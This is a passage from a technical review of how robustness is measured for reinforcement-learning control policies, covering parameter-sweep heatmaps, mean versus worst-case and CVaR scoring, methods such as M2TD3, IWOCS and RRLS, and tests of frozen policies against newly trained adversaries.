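Another way to avoid the problem is to draw the heatmap for one policy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) does this for a simulated mouse that has to find cheese in a maze. Its heatmaps cover 122 cheese positions with the same walls and starting point, and each uses only the first of eight training seeds. They revealed "blind spots", positions that a policy handled badly despite coping with most others. But one seed can't show whether the other seven had the same blind spots.

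### Normalized returns and colour scales

Researchers often rescale returns before plotting them, and the choice of reference can reverse a comparison. If they divide each policy's return by its own return in a mild cell, policy A drops to 17% in the harsh cell and policy B only to 87%. B looks far more robust, and the heatmap no longer shows that A scores 700 more in every mild cell. By the same measure, a policy that scores 300 everywhere gets 100%. Dividing both policies' returns by one common reference avoids this.

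Percentage gains over a baseline create a different problem, because they are largest where the baseline is weakest. In the RACER comparison, a penalty strength of $10^{-4}$ raised the robustness score on Walker-Run from 213.6 to 263.5, a gain of 50 points or 23%. On Hopper-Stand it raised the score from 93.0 to 131.8, which is a smaller gain in points (39) but a larger one in percent (42%). Reddi and colleagues use percentages to summarize 15 tasks. Their method, QARL, starts training with an almost random adversary and gradually makes it more purposeful. They report a 48.7% gain in robustness over SAC, a standard learning algorithm that they ran without an adversary, and a 10.1% gain for RARL. A reader needs the scores for each task to tell whether such a gain is spread evenly or comes mostly from a few tasks where SAC did badly.

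The colour scale can also mislead. If the plotting program fits the scale to each panel separately, a policy whose returns range from 2900 to 3000 spans the same colours, from deep blue to bright red, as one whose returns range from 0 to 3000. Readers can compare panels only if they share a scale, and even then a gap of a few hundred may be invisible. Reddi and colleagues print each method's average beside its heatmap, which helps, although the number has all the usual problems of an average. Printing the return in each cell would let readers check the colours and compute their own summaries.

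### Inside and outside the training range

A cell's meaning depends on how the policy was trained. A grid that runs from 0.4 to 1.6 in steps of 0.1 for both mass and friction has 169 cells. If the policy was trained with domain randomization from 0.7 to 1.3 on both axes, the training range covers 49 cells and the other 120 lie outside it. If the policy was trained against pushes in the nominal simulator, only the central cell matches the physics used in training.

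A single average over all 169 cells mixes results from inside and outside the training range. Separate averages for the inner 49 cells and the outer 120 would distinguish the benefit of training on a range from the ability to cope beyond it. Drawing the training range as a rectangle on the heatmap would take little effort.

When a test varies a force, the plot's axis can show where the training range ends. Reddi and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to cross a maze while an adversary blew wind at it from the side, then tested it at 0 to 4 times the training force, so everything above 1 is outside the training range. QARL's policy, which had learned to anchor one leg to the ground, still withstood four times the training force. RARL's policy did not, but RARL had already settled on a poor policy during training, so this failure is weak evidence of how well it extrapolates.

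### Pushes timed to the robot's movement

In each cell of a heatmap, mass and friction stay constant for the whole episode. A learned adversary can change its push at every time step in response to what the robot is doing. A policy may withstand any constant change in mass and friction but fail when given a small push at the wrong moment.

A simple model of a balancing robot shows why. Let $x$ be its sway away from upright, and suppose that its controller acts like a spring of stiffness $k$ with damping $c$:

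$$m\ddot x + c\dot x + kx = F.$$

With no push ($F=0$), the robot settles upright at $x=0$ whatever its mass, so a mass sweep finds nothing wrong. A constant push $F$ moves it to $x=F/k$. But if the push always points in the direction in which the robot is already swaying, it adds energy on every swing. The sway grows until damping removes energy as fast as the push supplies it, which for light damping happens at an amplitude of about

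$$\frac{2}{\pi\zeta}\cdot\frac{F}{k}, \qquad \zeta=\frac{c}{2\sqrt{km}}.$$

For a damping ratio $\zeta$ of 0.05, this displacement is about 13 times that from a constant push of the same strength. Walking robots move far less regularly than a spring, but the effect of pushing in step with their movement can build up in a similar way.

A grid can also be a much harder test than an adversary. On Cartpole-Balance, where a cart has to keep a pole upright, the QARL policies that Wu and colleagues trained scored 498 out of 500 against a newly trained adversary that could apply only a tiny force. Their robustness score on the grid was 295, so the adversary test alone would have made the task look solved.

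### Sweeps in recent papers

*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the sweep throughout training as well as at the end. The method trains a group of networks to estimate future returns and combines their estimates to make adversarial training more stable. Every five training iterations, the researchers remove the adversary, run the current policy over a predefined range of settings such as mass and friction, and average the returns to get what they call the robustness metric. Training lasts 200 iterations, so each learning curve has about 40 such points. The paper also presents heatmaps for the final policies.

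The same group kept this protocol for RACER in 2026. The following are the main features of the recent sweeps and of the QARL study, from which UACER took its experimental setup.

| Method and study | Parameters varied | When the sweep takes place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QARL (Reddi and colleagues) | Pairs of properties, such as mass and friction | After training |
| AD-RRL (*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*) | One at a time: mass, friction, gravity, motor strength | After training |
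| UACER (Wu and colleagues) | Properties such as mass and friction | Every five iterations, and after training |
| RACER (Wu and colleagues) | Properties including friction, mass and joint damping | Every five iterations, and after training |

None of these sweeps includes an active adversary. For policies trained against pushes, the sweep therefore tests a new disturbance channel in isolation. If such a policy does well with a heavier body, it can't be because it has learned to counter pushes, since none are applied during the sweep. However, the sweep doesn't test how the policy copes with a heavier body and a push together, which is a likely combination outside the simulator.

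The UACER study also uses the periodic sweeps to measure training stability. It calculates the percentage by which the grid average falls from one evaluation to the next, averaged over training. On Walker-Run, this was 1.7% for UACER and 4.5% for QARL. On Cheetah-Run, UACER was less stable than plain SAC, at 7.7% compared with 4.5%. A policy may still end up robust after unstable training.

Test episodes in a sweep run during training don't update the policy's weights, but their results can still influence the researchers' design choices. Wu and colleagues tried between 2 and 10 estimating networks, compared robustness scores on Walker-Run and Hopper-Hop, and chose 5, partly to limit computation. The final comparison with other methods includes those two tasks, so UACER's final heatmaps didn't test it on an entirely new grid.

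## Should robustness be scored by the average or the worst case?

Researchers usually reduce a grid of returns to a single score to rank two policies, and the choice of score can change the ranking. In the earlier five-cell example, policy A has a return of 3000 in each of the four mild cells and 500 in the one with a heavy torso, while policy B has 2300 and 2000. A has the higher mean, but B's lowest return is four times A's.

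### Five scores for one grid

Let $J(c)$ be a policy's expected return in cell $c$ of a grid with $K$ cells, and let $J_0$ be its return in the nominal environment, which here is one of the mild cells.

| Score | Formula | Question it answers | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_c J(c)$ | How well does the policy do on average, if all cells are equally likely? | 2500 | 2240 |
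| Minimum | $\min_c J(c)$ | How badly can it do in any single cell? | 500 | 2000 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 40% | Mean of the lowest two of five cells | How well does it do in the worst fraction of cells? | 1750 | 2150 |
| Retention | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_c J(c)\,/\,J_0$ | What share of the nominal return is left, on average? | 83% | 97% |
| Failure rate, threshold 1000 | Share of cells with $J(c)<1000$ | How often does it fall below a minimum useful return? | 20% | 0% |

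Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, comes from finance. Zeng and Dixit (2025), in *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, give the general formula for a fraction $\alpha$:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(J)=\sup_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\eta-\frac{\max(\eta-J,\,0)}{\alpha}\right].$$

For policy A and $\alpha=0.4$, the best choice of $\eta$ is 3000. One cell in five falls short of this by 2500, so the average shortfall across all cells is 500. Dividing by 0.4 gives a deduction of 1250, which leaves a CVaR of 1750. CVaR equals the mean at $\alpha=1$ and approaches the minimum as $\alpha$ shrinks. B scores higher than A until $\alpha$ reaches about 0.63, so even a fairly mild focus on bad cells changes the ranking.

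The failure rate depends heavily on its threshold. Both policies fail in one cell of five at a threshold of 2200, but raising it to 2500 makes B fail in all five while A still fails in only one. The threshold should come from the task, such as the return of a robot that stays upright for the whole episode. Retention already makes uniformly poor policies look better than they are, and it is meaningless when returns are negative, as they often are for Ant and HalfCheetah on hard settings.

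The minimum and the mean are more closely related than they look. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes, points out that the minimum is the lowest weighted mean over all possible weightings:

$$\min_{c} J(c)=\min_{w}\sum_{c} w_c\,J(c),\qquad w_c\ge 0,\quad \sum_c w_c=1.$$

Scoring by the minimum is thus like averaging under the most pessimistic beliefs about which environment will turn up. CVaR is also a pessimistic average, as *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* explains, but it limits each outcome's weight to at most $1/\alpha$ times its original value. In the five-cell grid with $\alpha=0.4$, no cell can get more than half the weight, so the two worst cells get half each and A again scores $0.5\times500+0.5\times3000=1750$.

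The minimum also leaves out every result outside the worst cell. In an example from Grand-Clément, one policy earns 1 in each of two environments and another earns 1 in the first and 2 in the second. Their minimums are equal, but nobody would prefer the first policy, so he suggests breaking such ties by the sum. A third policy, which earns 0.5 and 4, has the highest mean of the three but the lowest minimum. Whether it is the best choice depends on how much losing 0.5 in the first environment matters.

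### Worst environment, worst seed, worst episode

"Worst-case return" can mean the lowest average return in any environment, the return of the least successful training run, or the lowest return in any single episode. Papers often don't specify which they mean, and the values can differ widely. For example, if a policy falls immediately in half of its episodes in its worst environment and scores 3000 in the rest, its average return there is about 1500, but its lowest episode return is about zero.

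Even for the worst environment, the order of the calculation matters. Take the earlier example of five policies from the same method, each of which scores zero in one cell and 3000 elsewhere, with a different bad cell for each seed. Averaging over seeds and then taking the minimum gives 2400. Taking each policy's own minimum and then averaging gives zero. In general, with $J_k(c)$ for the return of seed $k$ and $S$ seeds,

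$$\frac{1}{S}\sum_{k}\min_c J_k(c)\;\le\;\min_c\frac{1}{S}\sum_k J_k(c).$$

For someone who will deploy a single policy, it is more useful to find each trained policy's worst-case score and then average over seeds than to average over seeds first. Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022) calculate the score this way in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*. But the average doesn't show how bad the least successful training run was.

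CVaR has the same ambiguity. Zeng and Dixit apply it to the returns of episodes in one environment, so their worst 25% is the quarter of episodes with the lowest returns there, whereas the 40% in the table above refers to environments. The episode version also bounds the failure rate, because if the mean return of the worst 5% of episodes is at least some threshold, at most 5% of episodes can fall below it.

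### Parameters that stay fixed and parameters that change

A worst case also depends on whether the environment may change during an episode. Let $\Omega$ be the set of allowed masses, for instance. In the fixed version, the adversary picks one mass $\omega$ before the episode and the robot keeps it. In the changing version, it can pick a new mass $\omega_t$ at every time step. An adversary that can change the mass can also choose to leave it alone, so it has every option of the fixed adversary and more. For any policy $\pi$,

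$$\min_{\omega_0,\omega_1,\ldots\in\Omega} J(\pi;\omega_0,\omega_1,\ldots)\;\le\;\min_{\omega\in\Omega}J(\pi;\omega,\omega,\ldots).$$

The changing version therefore gives a lower bound on the fixed one, provided that both allow the same values.

The worst-case score can be much lower when an adversary can change the robot's mass mid-hop than when the mass stays fixed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hopping robot's return is the sum of a take-off score and a landing score, and that neither affects the other. With a light torso the scores are 1400 and 600, for a total of 2000. With a heavy torso they are 700 and 1400, for a total of 2100. The worst fixed mass is therefore the light one. An adversary that makes the torso heavy at take-off and light on landing cuts the total to 1300, but no real torso changes mass this way.

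*On Practical Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes the well-known result that the two versions have the same value when the policy depends only on the current state and the problem has an infinite horizon with discounted rewards. The result also requires a *rectangular* uncertainty set, in which the adversary can choose the dynamics separately for every state and action. Such an adversary can already use one mass for take-off states and another for landing states. Since the policy never changes, the adversary gains nothing by choosing differently the next time the robot reaches the same state.

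Torso mass doesn't work like this, because one number affects the dynamics in every state. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) acknowledge that the usual MuJoCo parameter sets aren't rectangular, so the equality isn't guaranteed for them.

Whether to keep the parameters fixed during an episode or let them change depends on the application. Tanabe and colleagues give two examples that call for fixed parameters, mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly from one another and a single arm that ages too slowly to change within an episode. The parameters should change during the episode if they represent gusts of wind or a floor with icy patches.

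They also have evidence that training for the wrong version of the worst case lowers worst-case return. M3DDPG, one of their baselines, assumes the worst parameters at every step, while their own M2-DDPG assumes one fixed worst setting. Both build on the same learning algorithm. When they tested the policies with fixed parameters, M2-DDPG had the higher worst-case return on 17 of 19 tasks. The results were very close on the other two, both of which involve a humanoid that has to stand up.

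### M2TD3: training for the worst physical parameters

Tanabe and colleagues developed M2TD3 to maximize the return under the worst fixed parameters. Its value network, which estimates future return, takes the physical parameters as an extra input, so it can predict how the policy would do on a heavier robot, for example. The method keeps five candidates for the worst setting. At each update, it finds the candidate with the lowest predicted return, adjusts the policy to do better there, and moves that candidate towards even worse values. It replaces candidates that come too close to another one or are rarely the worst.

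Keeping several candidates for the worst setting helps because that setting can change abruptly. During training on HalfCheetah, the worst friction value switched among 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0. On InvertedPendulum with a variable pole mass, the worst-case return averaged 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten.

The study has 19 tasks, built from six robots by varying one to three masses or friction values. The researchers trained each method ten times per task. They then tested each trained policy on every combination of ten equally spaced values per parameter, which makes 10, 100 or 1,000 combinations, and averaged 30 episodes for each. The lowest average was the policy's worst-case score.

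The domain randomization baseline and M2TD3 both used the TD3 algorithm, but the RARL baseline used DDPG, an older and less stable predecessor. So the fair comparison for RARL is M2-DDPG, the DDPG version of M2TD3. The table gives the worst-case return followed by the average over the grid for six of the tasks.

| Task and varied parameters | RARL (DDPG) | M2-DDPG | Domain randomization (TD3) | M2TD3 |
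| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant: torso and leg mass | −1770 / −1000 | 950 / 3030 | 1640 / 6320 | 4130 / 5440 |
| HalfCheetah: friction, torso mass | −700 / −80 | 2540 / 3910 | 2120 / 5790 | 2610 / 4350 |
| Hopper: friction 0.1 to 3.0 | 332 / 380 | 538 / 1790 | 528 / 2570 | 621 / 2680 |
| Hopper: friction 0.1 to 2.0 | 510 / 560 | 1400 / 1570 | 3420 / 3440 | 2880 / 2960 |
| InvertedPendulum: pole mass | 153 / 421 | 649 / 879 | 318 / 932 | 822 / 966 |
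| Walker: friction, torso and thigh mass | 0 / 210 | 820 / 2480 | 1320 / 4480 | 1940 / 4270 |

Over all 19 tasks, M2TD3 has a higher worst-case return than domain randomization on 13, and domain randomization has a higher average on 13. M2TD3 wins by both scores on six tasks and domain randomization wins by both on another six. On the remaining seven, the choice of score decides the winner. (Some of these gaps are smaller than the uncertainty from ten training runs.)

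The learning algorithm matters about as much as the training objective. Judged by worst-case return, training for the worst case with TD3 beats domain randomization on 13 tasks. With DDPG, it beats the same domain-randomized policies on only seven. A reader who compared RARL directly with domain randomization would therefore blame the adversary for some of the poor results caused by DDPG.

RARL still does badly in the fair comparison, where M2-DDPG has a higher worst-case return on all 19 tasks. Tanabe and colleagues attribute this to the alternating updates. In their example, one player picks $x$ to maximize $y^2-x^2+axy$ and the other picks $y$ to minimize it. The solution is $x=y=0$. But if the players take turns choosing their best response to each other, $x$ becomes $\tfrac{a}{2}y$ and then $y$ becomes $-\tfrac{a}{2}x$, so for $a>2$ the values grow without limit. RARL reduces this instability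 by stopping each side's training before it reaches a best response, but the researchers argue that some remains.

However, the adversary in this version of RARL chooses masses and friction, whereas the one in the 2017 method pushes the robot. The results are therefore evidence about alternating training over physical parameters, and don't show how well policies trained against pushes cope with changes in those parameters. A run with TRPO, the learner used in 2017, also did badly, averaging 349 on Hopper with variable friction. The best Hopper policies from 2017 scored about 3,600 in the nominal environment, so this baseline seems to have barely learned to hop.

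### IWOCS: two ways to search for the worst case

Zouitine and colleagues replace the game between two learners with a series of ordinary training runs. Their method, IWOCS (incremental worst-case search), works as follows:

1. Train a default policy with domain randomization.
2. Search the parameter set for the setting where the current policy does worst.
3. Train an ordinary policy for that one setting and add it to a collection.
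4. In each state, use the policy from the collection with the lowest predicted return, ignoring any whose training didn't cover similar states. If none is left, use the default policy.
5. Go back to step 2, and stop when the search finds nothing worse than the collection already predicts.

They tried two methods for the search in step 2. The first, which Tanabe and colleagues also use, tests every point of a regular grid. The second, CMA-ES, is an evolutionary algorithm that draws a batch of settings from a bell-shaped distribution, measures the policy's return at each, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the settings where the policy did worst. They used six batches of 100 settings. A grid with ten values for each of six parameters would need a million tests, so only CMA-ES is practical when there are many parameters.

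On 11 tasks with two or three parameters, the version with grid search averaged 2.04 and the version with CMA-ES averaged 1.88, on a scale where ordinary TD3 scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. But the scale is wrong for five tasks. On Hopper with two parameters, for example, the published values are correct only if TD3's worst-case return was 21, whereas Tanabe and colleagues report 210. The raw returns are more reliable, and by that measure grid search did better on nine tasks, CMA-ES did better on one, and they tied on InvertedPendulum.

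The evolutionary search came fairly close to the grid search, and it may have been at an unfair disadvantage because the final test also used a regular grid. The comparison is also indirect, since it measures the policies that training produced. It would be more informative to run both searches on the same frozen policy and see which finds the lower return.

IWOCS has much higher worst-case returns than M2TD3 on some tasks. On Hopper with variable friction and torso mass, IWOCS with grid search scored 3358, compared with 533 for M2TD3. But the researchers copied the baseline scores from Tanabe and colleagues. IWOCS also learns with SAC, which scored about 1400 on this task even when trained only in the nominal environment.

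In the search logs, the default policy scored 3350 at the worst setting the search could find, and the final score was practically the same, so almost all of the lead on this task existed before the worst-case training began. On HalfCheetah, the search clearly helped, raising the worst return from 1570 for the default policy to about 3020 in most runs.

An experimenter can't pick one "hardest setting" and test every policy there, because the worst setting can change with the policy. In the logs, the default Hopper policy did worst with a torso mass of 0.1 and a friction of 2.13, well inside the friction range of 0.1 to 3.0. For the humanoid, the worst setting often changed after a round of training, in some runs from a heavy right foot to a very light one.

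### RRLS: the same learner for every method

Zouitine and colleagues built RRLS to make such comparisons more uniform. The suite covers the same six robots, with sets of one, two or three physical parameters (at most two for InvertedPendulum). They tested the three-parameter sets on the five robots other than InvertedPendulum and used TD3 for every method. Each method had ten seeds, with five episodes per seed in every cell. The table again gives the worst-case return followed by the average.

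| Robot | Ordinary TD3 | RARL | Domain randomization | M2TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | −124 / 2600 | 960 / 4651 | 20 / 7501 | 2323 / 5577 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 / 2351 | −212 / 207 | 2211 / 6170 | 2032 / 4001 |
| Hopper | 69 / 733 | 170 / 276 | 245 / 1688 | 274 / 1193 |
| HumanoidStandup | 64,577 / 100,533 | 67,822 / 104,765 | 64,887 / 110,940 | 71,901 / 109,598 |
| Walker | 114 / 2965 | 360 / 2493 | 1318 / 4611 | 2214 / 4311 |

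Domain randomization has the highest average on all five robots, and M2TD3 has the highest worst-case return on all but HalfCheetah. RARL improves on ordinary TD3 in the worst case every time, but its average is lower on HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker. Domain randomization beats RARL in the worst case on those same three robots. (The paper's text has this the wrong way round.)

Many of the differences are uncertain. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3 leads ordinary TD3 by about 7,300 in the worst case, but M2TD3's results vary by about 24,000. Worst-case scores also replicate less well than averages. On Ant with three variable masses, M2TD3's worst-case return was 100 in the 2022 study and 2323 in RRLS, which uses the original M2TD3 code, while the average roughly doubled, from 2660 to 5577. Different versions of the simulated robot may explain part of these discrepancies.

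In both studies, the test grid covers the same parameter set that the robust methods trained on. The average over the grid is therefore close to domain randomization's training objective, and the minimum is close to M2TD3's. Each method tends to score best on the measure it was trained to maximize, which is good evidence that the optimization works but not evidence about environments outside that parameter set. Only ordinary TD3, which was trained with default parameters, is tested mostly outside its training conditions.

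RRLS could already be used for a held-out test. It lets the user change the masses of 13 body parts on Ant, but its three-parameter set varies only the torso and two front-leg parts. An experimenter could train on those three and test with heavier back legs.

### What the mean hides and the minimum exaggerates

The mean is easier to estimate and train for, since every cell contributes to it. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that domain randomization sometimes wins even by worst-case return, as it did on Hopper with the narrower friction range, because training on the mean is more stable. The mean may also be the right score for a company with a thousand robots, as long as a failure does no harm beyond the lost return.

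The mean score can hide a near-total failure. Ordinary TD3 scores 1000 on the nominal InvertedPendulum, but when Tanabe and colleagues varied the pole mass, it averaged 734 and scored only 24 in the worst case. The mean also depends on how likely each environment is assumed to be. In HumanoidStandup, where the torso mass varies from 0.1 to 16 around a nominal 8.32, a uniform average treats a torso with almost no mass as being as likely as the nominal one.

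The minimum return needs no probabilities, so it suits someone who can't tolerate a single failure and has no data on how often each condition occurs. But it does need limits on the tested conditions, and can depend on them very strongly. The ordinary TD3 policies for Hopper, which trained only at nominal friction, had a worst-case return of 400 when friction went up to 3.0 and 2840 when it went up to only 2.0. Lowering the limit raised the average much less, from 2390 to 2970. The minimum here depends mostly on whether the range includes frictions above 2.0.

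Random variation makes the minimum look worse than it is, especially on large grids. Suppose a policy's true return is 3000 in every cell and single episodes vary around it with a standard deviation of 600. Averages over 30 episodes then have a standard error of about 110. The lowest average is typically about 1.5 standard errors too low on a grid of ten cells and 3.2 on a grid of 1,000, so the measured minimum is around 2830 on the first and 2645 on the second. With only five episodes per cell, it drops to about 2130 on the larger grid. Rerunning the lowest cell with fresh episodes removes this bias. The measured minimum can also be too high, if the policy fails only in a narrow range between two grid points.

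CVaR, the mean of a chosen fraction of the worst returns, depends less on a single result than the minimum does. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) reports the minimum return and the means of the worst 1% and worst 5% for three training methods on HalfCheetah and Hopper under attack. For a method called Radial on HalfCheetah, the three scores were close together, at 4045, 4058 and 4146, but their standard deviations were 1099, 51 and 12. The minimum was noisier than the 1% score for every method on both robots, but it wasn't always noisier than the 5% score, so averaging over more of the tail doesn't guarantee a steadier number.

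*Robust Successor Features* (2026) calls worst-case analysis "overly pessimistic" because it treats the environment as an opponent, and points to methods that average over only part of the uncertainty set. Kim and Sreenath raise a more practical objection, that an exact worst-case calculation takes a great deal of computation and the usual approximations sacrifice nominal performance for conservative guarantees. The first objection is weaker for testing than for training. A slippery floor can make a robot fall without an opponent, and a user may well want to know how the policy performs there. But if the uncertainty set contains conditions that will never occur, the worst-case score may be irrelevant.

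Choosing a fraction for CVaR is no easier than choosing a range. Zeng and Dixit trained policies for a four-legged robot at five levels of caution and tested them in eight unfamiliar simulated settings, with changes to the dynamics, contacts, sensor noise and terrain. No level was best in all eight. A cautious policy may cope with rocks but be needlessly slow on flat ground. They then let the robot try the policies on site and choose one based on the returns it received, which took less than two minutes. This method works only where a few bad episodes are acceptable.

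For a policy that has to work the first time, it helps to calculate the minimum score over several increasingly wide ranges of conditions. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for a coin-toss problem, where the probability of heads varies from 0.5 to 0.7, then from 0.4 to 0.8, then from 0.3 to 0.9. The policy that was best in training stays ahead when conditions differ little from training, and the robust method does better only when they differ more. Policies A and B follow the same pattern, with A having the higher minimum over the four mild cells, 3000 to 2300, and B having the higher minimum once the range includes the heavy torso. A user who knows roughly how heavy the real robot could be can then choose which policy to deploy.

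## How does a frozen policy fare against a newly trained adversary?

A grid of masses and friction values covers only the conditions the experimenter thought to include, whereas a newly trained adversary searches for the policy's weaknesses. Pinto and colleagues ran a test with such an adversary in 2017. The result of any such test depends heavily on how well the adversary learns.

### From a frozen policy to a score

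1. Stop training the protagonist and fix everything that affects its actions, including any running averages that the program uses to rescale observations.
2. Choose a disturbance channel and a limit, and give a new adversary random initial weights.
3. Train the adversary against the frozen policy, with $-r$ as its reward whenever the protagonist's reward is $r$.
4. Freeze the adversary too, run the pair on fresh episodes, and average the returns.

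During adversarial training, each agent has to learn while the other keeps changing. Freezing the protagonist removes this difficulty. Let $P(s'\mid s,a,\bar a)$ be the probability that the robot moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ when the protagonist picks action $a$ and the adversary picks disturbance $\bar a$, and let $\pi(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the frozen policy picks $a$. For the adversary, the probability of reaching $s'$ is then

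$$\hat P(s'\mid s,\bar a)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,\bar a),$$

with an integral in place of the sum when actions are continuous. Nothing in this expression changes during the test, so the policy and the simulator together form one fixed environment. Finding the best adversary is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and any standard algorithm can work on it. The algorithm only has to run the policy and doesn't need access to its weights.

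*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applies the same argument to attacks on observations. The adversary feeds the policy a false state $\hat s$ close to the true one, without disturbing the robot itself, so the sum contains $\pi(a\mid\hat s)$ instead of $\pi(a\mid s)$. Under mild conditions, an optimal adversary exists, and it produces the policy's worst-case return. In a small grid world, where this adversary can be computed exactly, shifting the observed position by one square was enough to steer an otherwise perfect policy into a trap repeatedly.

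On simulated robots, a neural network has to approximate the optimal adversary, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks. Their learned adversary was still much stronger than earlier attacks. Against ordinary Ant and HalfCheetah policies, a previous attack made the robot stop, which left it a small positive return, while the learned adversary made it run backwards, which made the return strongly negative.

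The argument assumes that the policy has no memory. If the policy does have memory, its next action also depends on what it has stored, and the adversary faces an ordinary learning problem only if it can see that memory. An adversary that sees only the robot's joints has to guess the rest, which makes a strong attack harder to learn.

### Why a weak attacker flatters the policy

Let $\mathcal{N}$ be the set of all adversaries allowed by the chosen channel and limit, and let $\hat\nu$ be the one that training found. Writing $J(\pi,\nu)$ for the policy's expected return against adversary $\nu$,

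$$J(\pi,\hat\nu)\;\ge\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}}J(\pi,\nu).$$

The right-hand side is the true worst-case return. Apart from measurement noise, the test can therefore overstate the policy's robustness but not understate it. If the adversary makes the robot fall, the policy is vulnerable. If the robot stays up, either the policy is robust or the adversary learned badly, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

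Rankings can also be wrong. Suppose policy C scores 2400 against its adversary and policy D scores 1900 against its own. If their true worst cases are 1000 and 1800, D is more robust, but C ranks higher because its adversary failed to find its worst case.

The simplest remedy is to train several adversaries from different random weights. Suppose three adversaries trained against the same policy leave it with average returns of 2400, 1900 and 2200. The mean, 2167, describes a typical attack run, but the worst-case return is at most 1900, so the experimenter should keep the second adversary.

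The lowest of three noisy averages, like the lowest cell of a grid, is probably a little too low. The experimenter therefore runs the chosen adversary on, say, 200 new episodes and reports the new average, perhaps 1980. This average still doesn't account for adversaries that the search missed.

Dong and colleagues prove a result that helps to decide how many restarts are enough. They consider adversaries drawn at random, and the calculation carries over to restarts. If each one has probability $q$ of coming within some tolerance of the worst case, the chance that all $m$ of them miss is $(1-q)^m$. To keep that chance below $\delta$, the experimenter needs

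$$m\;\ge\;\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-q)}.$$

With $q=0.2$ and $\delta=0.05$, this comes to 14 restarts. In practice $q$ is unknown, but the spread of the results gives a rough idea of it. If ten restarts all end near 1900, more will probably add little, although all ten may have missed the same rare weakness. If only one of three ends that low, a fourth might well end lower still.

### Budget, information and equal effort

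The adversary's training time matters because some policies take longer to break. Behzadan and Hsu (2019), in *RL-Based Method for Benchmarking the Adversarial Resilience and Robustness*, tested three policies that balance a pole on a cart, trained with the standard algorithms DQN, A2C and PPO. At each step, the adversary could force the policy to take the action that the policy's own estimates rated worst, with a fixed penalty for each intervention. They trained the adversary until its results had been stable for 200 episodes. The DQN policy was the least robust of the three, but the adversary needed the most training against it, so a short, fixed training period might have made it look the most robust. Behzadan and Hsu acknowledge that even a stable result may not be the global optimum.

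What the adversary observes can have a surprising effect. In *Targeted Query-based Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lee, Esfandiari and colleagues (2020) attacked policies that drive a small simulated robot to a goal. The adversary added its own numbers to the motor commands and was rewarded for bringing the robot to a wrong goal. One version of the adversary received the robot's sensor readings, its motor commands and the distance to the wrong goal. The other received only the commands and the distance.

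Of five policies for a simple robot called Point, the better-informed adversary learned to attack two successfully, and the less-informed one learned to attack four. On average, the better-informed adversary led the robot to the wrong goal 6.2 times per episode, and the less-informed one did so 11.1 times. On the more complex Car robot, the figures were 1.5 and 5.5. An adversary that sees more can ignore the extra readings, so the best possible one must be at least as strong as the best one that sees less. The extra information had made learning harder, and at least two Point policies that seemed to withstand the better-informed adversary were vulnerable. An experimenter should therefore try more than one set of observations for the adversary.

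For a fair comparison, the adversary trained against each policy should also get the same number of training steps and restarts, the same tuning of its settings, and the same force limit. If any adversary is still improving when training ends, all of them should be trained for longer. Comparing each trained adversary with random noise at the same force limit also helps, because an adversary that does no more harm than noise hasn't learned much.

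### The same policy under different attackers

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, measured how much the attacker's learning method matters for attacks on observations. One of their baselines, which they call SA-RL, was the direct method of Zhang and colleagues. It chooses a false value for every number in the observation, or 111 values per step on Ant. In their own method, PA-AD, a learned "director" chooses a target action for the robot, and a separate calculation finds the permitted false observation that brings the policy closest to that action. On Ant, the director chooses only eight numbers per step, one for each motor. But the calculation uses the policy's weights, so PA-AD needs more access than SA-RL does.

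The difference was extreme on the video game Pong, where scores range from −21 to 21 and observations are images. An ordinary DQN policy scored 21 under random noise, 20 under SA-RL and −21 under PA-AD, although both adversaries had trained for the same number of steps. The policy would have looked almost perfectly robust if tested only against SA-RL, but comparing that score with the one under random noise would have shown that the SA-RL attack had failed.

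The table shows average returns for policies trained for robustness. SA-PPO penalizes a policy for changing its action when the observation changes slightly. ATLA-PPO alternates between training the policy and training an SA-RL adversary, and PA-ATLA-PPO does the same with a PA-AD adversary.

| Robot and training method | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | PA-AD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant, SA-PPO | 4292 | 4986 | 2511 | −1296 |
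| Ant, ATLA-PPO | 5359 | 5366 | 3765 | 220 |
| Ant, PA-ATLA-PPO | 5469 | 5496 | 3694 | 2986 |
| Hopper, ATLA-PPO | 3291 | 3165 | 1772 | 1232 |
| Hopper, PA-ATLA-PPO | 3449 | 3325 | 1529 | 2521 |

ATLA-PPO kept about 70% of its return on Ant against SA-RL, the kind of adversary it had trained with, but only 4% against PA-AD, which used the same channel and the same limit. A new adversary that learns the same way as the training adversary may therefore search mainly among attacks the policy has already learned to resist.

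PA-AD isn't always the stronger attack, though. On Hopper, SA-RL reduced PA-ATLA-PPO's score to 1529, almost 1,000 below its score under PA-AD. PA-ATLA-PPO leads ATLA-PPO on this robot by 1289 under PA-AD alone, but by only 297 when each policy is judged by the lower of its two scores.

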